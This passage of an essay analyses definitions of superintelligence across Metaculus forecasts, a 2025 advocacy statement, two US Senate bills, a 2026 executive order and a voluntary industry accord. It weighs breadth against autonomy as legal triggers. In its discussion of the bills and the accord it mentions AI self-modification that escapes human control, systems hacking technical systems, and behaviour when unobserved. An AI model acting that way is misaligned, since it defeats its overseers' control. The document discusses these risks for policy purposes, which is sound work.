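The hypothetical model would do better on Barnett's question, because an oracle only has to answer questions. The model would answer them better than anyone alive, so it would count as a superintelligent oracle unless "superintelligent" requires a large margin. If nobody had built a weak AGI before it, it would probably also be the first weak AGI, and the answer to Barnett's question would be zero months.

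The table gives the median forecasts for Barnett's oracle and casens's superintelligent AI, in months after weak AGI.

| When | Superintelligent oracle | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| late 2024 | 19.7 (231 forecasters) | 42.2 (283 forecasters) |
| October 2025 | 22.4 (240 forecasters) | 32.6 (332 forecasters) |

By late October 2026, the median for superintelligent AI on Metaculus had fallen to 28.1 months.

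The ten-month difference between the October 2025 medians isn't a reliable estimate of how long forecasters expected AI to need to get from answering questions to doing everything. At least 92 of the people who forecast superintelligent AI hadn't forecast the oracle, so the two medians come from different groups. The medians also changed over time. At another point that autumn, when the oracle question had 239 forecasters instead of 240, its median on Metaculus was 21.2 months.

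Even if the same people had answered both questions, subtracting one median from the other wouldn't necessarily give the median difference between their answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely.

| Future | Months to the oracle | Months to superintelligent AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots prove very hard | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| everything takes a while | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| a slow start, then a rush | 30 | 32 | 2 |
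| median | 20 | 32 | 5 |

Subtracting the medians gives 12 months, but her median gap is only 5.

Adding medians causes a similar problem. In October 2026 the median date for weak AGI was 3 September 2027, and adding the median gap of 28.1 months between weak AGI and superintelligence gives early January 2030. But the median date for the "first general AI system", a separate Metaculus question, was 8 November 2030. Together, these figures would put superintelligent AI ten months before general AI, although a system that equalled the best humans at everything would presumably be general.

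Commenters on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggested several explanations for a similar puzzle. Besides the arithmetic of medians, they proposed that people with different ideas about AI answer different questions, and that forecasters find it difficult to keep all their forecasts up to date. Old forecasts do seem to be part of the explanation. In late October 2026, the combined forecast still gave weak AGI a one in four chance of arriving before 23 September 2026. Some forecasters may have thought it had already arrived, but others had probably not looked at the question for a while.

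### Disagreeing about the word or about the pace

Two people can give different dates for superintelligence because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they mean different things by "superintelligence". Keeping a question's wording fixed helps to separate the two. If the definition of superintelligent AI stayed the same, the median must have fallen from 42.2 months to 28.1 because people changed their minds about the pace of progress, or because 74 more forecasters joined. The median date for weak AGI, by contrast, ended up within about a month of its value two years earlier.

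The gap between the two questions' medians at a given time shows roughly how much the definition matters. It was about 22 months in late 2024 and 10 months in October 2025, so choosing between these two definitions seems to move the date by a year or two. Uncertainty about the pace of progress was much larger. In October 2025, the combined forecast gave a one in four chance that the oracle would arrive within about 5 months of weak AGI, and a one in four chance that it would take more than 159 months, or over 13 years.

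The definition can matter much more when it requires a margin over the best human. If the best expert is four standard deviations above the median professional, an AI that starts level with the median has to improve by four standard deviations to match her, but by twelve to meet the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence.

| Speed of improvement | Time to match the best expert | Time to superintelligence |
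|---|---|---|
| one standard deviation a year | 4 years | 12 years |
| three standard deviations a year | 16 months | 4 years |

A predicted date for superintelligence means very little without an account of what the machine could do by then. Someone who expects slow progress and uses the lower threshold, matching the best experts, can predict superintelligence in four years. Someone who expects progress three times as fast and uses the higher threshold can give the same date, yet think that machines will match the best experts in 16 months.

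The table assumes progress at a steady speed. If Good was right about an intelligence explosion, progress would speed up after AI passed the best expert, and the two milestones would be closer together. The definition therefore matters less to people who expect an explosion, who think AI would cross most of the thresholds at around the same time, than to people who expect steady progress.

### A statement, two bills and an accord

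In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The statement describes superintelligence as something that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

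This threshold requires both breadth and a large margin. The hypothetical model fits "essentially all cognitive tasks" well, but if its lead is tiny, it doesn't "significantly" outperform anyone. "All humans" is also ambiguous, since it could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The description doesn't mention autonomy, so the prohibition would cover an oracle, which only answers questions, if its lead were large enough. Loose wording does little harm in a statement that only has to gather signatures, and may even have helped, but nobody could enforce the prohibition as written.

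American legislators have tried to be more exact. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, three characteristics:

- It can enable software to "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" while pursuing broad goals in open-ended settings.
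- It can enable software to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It can enable software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve itself in ways that might escape human control.

The hypothetical model easily meets the condition on breadth, because "most" is less than "every" and matching humans is enough. It also easily meets the condition on autonomy, which covers AI that *enables* software to operate autonomously, as this model does for its scaffold. If the company has no scaffold, it could soon add one, and the definition includes AI that someone could easily modify. So a company probably couldn't escape the definition by selling the model as an oracle.

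The remaining condition is self-modification. A model that writes better code than any engineer has the skill to rewrite its own scaffold, or to train a better version of itself if it has the computers. The word "potentially" means that a model could count even if it has never tried to change itself. The hypothetical model therefore probably meets all three conditions, though a defendant could argue that a model with no access to its own files can't modify anything.

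Very little in the bill depends on this definition. It would require developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence comes up only in the programme's work. Staff would watch for it, help Congress judge how close AI systems were to it, and draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

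A version of the hypothetical model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would thus meet the bill's definition of superintelligence but be exempt from its requirements, while a mediocre model trained with twice as many operations would be subject to them. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different criterion, but Congress would have to approve it. The amount of computing is a proxy for what the drafters cared about, like the words "in orbit" in the Outer Space Treaty. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that works on catastrophic risks from AI, supports the bill mainly because it would create an institution that could keep up with a fast-changing field, a benefit that doesn't require a good definition of superintelligence. Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026.

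Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose an outright ban on artificial superintelligence. According to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is an artificial superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

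The first of these reads like the Hawley-Blumenthal definition without autonomy and self-modification, and with "most" weakened to "a broad range of". These changes bring it closer to a definition of AGI. The hypothetical model obviously meets it, even as an oracle that a person supervises at every step. Existing models may meet it too. Chen and colleagues argue that today's language models can do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can, and if they are right, the ban covers products already on sale. Others could point to the freelance projects that AI agents mostly fail and answer that the range isn't broad enough yet. The summary doesn't specify which humans the system has to match, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

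This vagueness would matter because people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved. The bill's full text may be more precise than the one-page summary.

The White House now uses the word even more loosely. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints in full, uses federal law's definition of AI, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. This covers any machine-based system that serves objectives people have set by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that affect real or virtual environments. Because the definition sets no requirement for breadth, margin over humans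 or autonomy, it includes both the hypothetical model and a spam filter.

The definition is provisional, and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one that reflects the abilities of the newest systems. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that only Congress can change the definition in the statute, and that a broader or narrower one could change which products existing laws cover. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative* adds that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and industry standards. Trump has also announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, will make the term mandatory, although The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could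 face a free-speech challenge. If "super intelligence" comes to mean all AI, a law against "artificial superintelligence" will be easy to misread.

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The long extracts in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* contain no definition of super intelligence. The commitments apply to "frontier models", roughly the most advanced models that companies have. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members. If one of the six built the hypothetical model, these commitments would apply whether or not the model was superintelligent.

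| Text | What triggers it | Is the hypothetical model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | breadth and margin | unclear, if its lead is small |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, definition | breadth, autonomy and self-modification together | probably |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, duties | computing power used in training | depends on how its developer trained it |
| Sanders-Casar summary | breadth, or the ability to disempower humanity | yes |
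| Executive order | being AI at all | yes, like a spam filter |
| White House accord | being a signatory's frontier model | yes, if a signatory built it |

### Breadth or autonomy as a legal trigger

The main argument for a threshold based on breadth is that regulators can check it before a company releases a model. They can give the model a fixed set of tasks under controlled conditions and compare it with people. "Most tasks", as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, is also far easier to test than "every task". If a model wins on 65 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a list, a tester can be about 95% confident that it wins on between 55% and 74% of the list, and therefore on most of it. The regulator still has to write the list, and the company will want to dispute what is on it.

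Breadth is also a property of the model, whereas autonomy depends partly on how its owner uses it. The kettle company could require a human signature on every email on the day of the inspection and drop the requirement the following week. If a law applied only to autonomous systems, regulators would have to keep monitoring every customer, because a customer could turn an oracle into an agent without telling anyone. An oracle can also do harm without acting, for example by giving good instructions to someone who wants to make a weapon and can carry them out himself.

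The case for a threshold based on autonomy is that most of those who want to ban superintelligence fear losing control of it, and a system that answers a question and stops is much easier to control than one that runs for months with a budget. The accord commits its signatories to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that this is important because companies now connect frontier models to software tools and other systems, instead of using them only to generate text or images. A threshold based on autonomy would target that kind of use without restricting a brilliant medical system that only answers questions. A ban based on breadth would deprive patients of that system even if nobody had ever connected it to anything.

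Autonomy is harder to test in advance. To find out whether a system can run a four-month launch, a tester has to let it run something similar, and METR's experience shows how quickly models become too capable for the available long tasks. It is harder still to find out what the system would do when nobody is checking. Lawmakers could instead regulate bad behaviour once it occurs, but that is also difficult to define. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts it as a "loss-of-control scenario" when a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, includes a chatbot writing 250 words when asked for 200.

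A ban on *developing* superintelligence raises a problem for both thresholds, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A company would learn that it had broken the law only when it tested the finished model, and its staff might then face prison. Computing power is a crude trigger, but probably the best argument for using it is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Sanders and Casar avoid the problem by also pausing all advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules in place.

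A legislator can use different triggers for different duties. She could use computing power to determine who must submit a model for testing and breadth to determine which models need outside scrutiny before release. She could also require special permission before anyone connects a very broad model to tools and lets it run unattended. A regulator could then apply each duty using information available at the time, without deciding whether any of the models was superintelligent.
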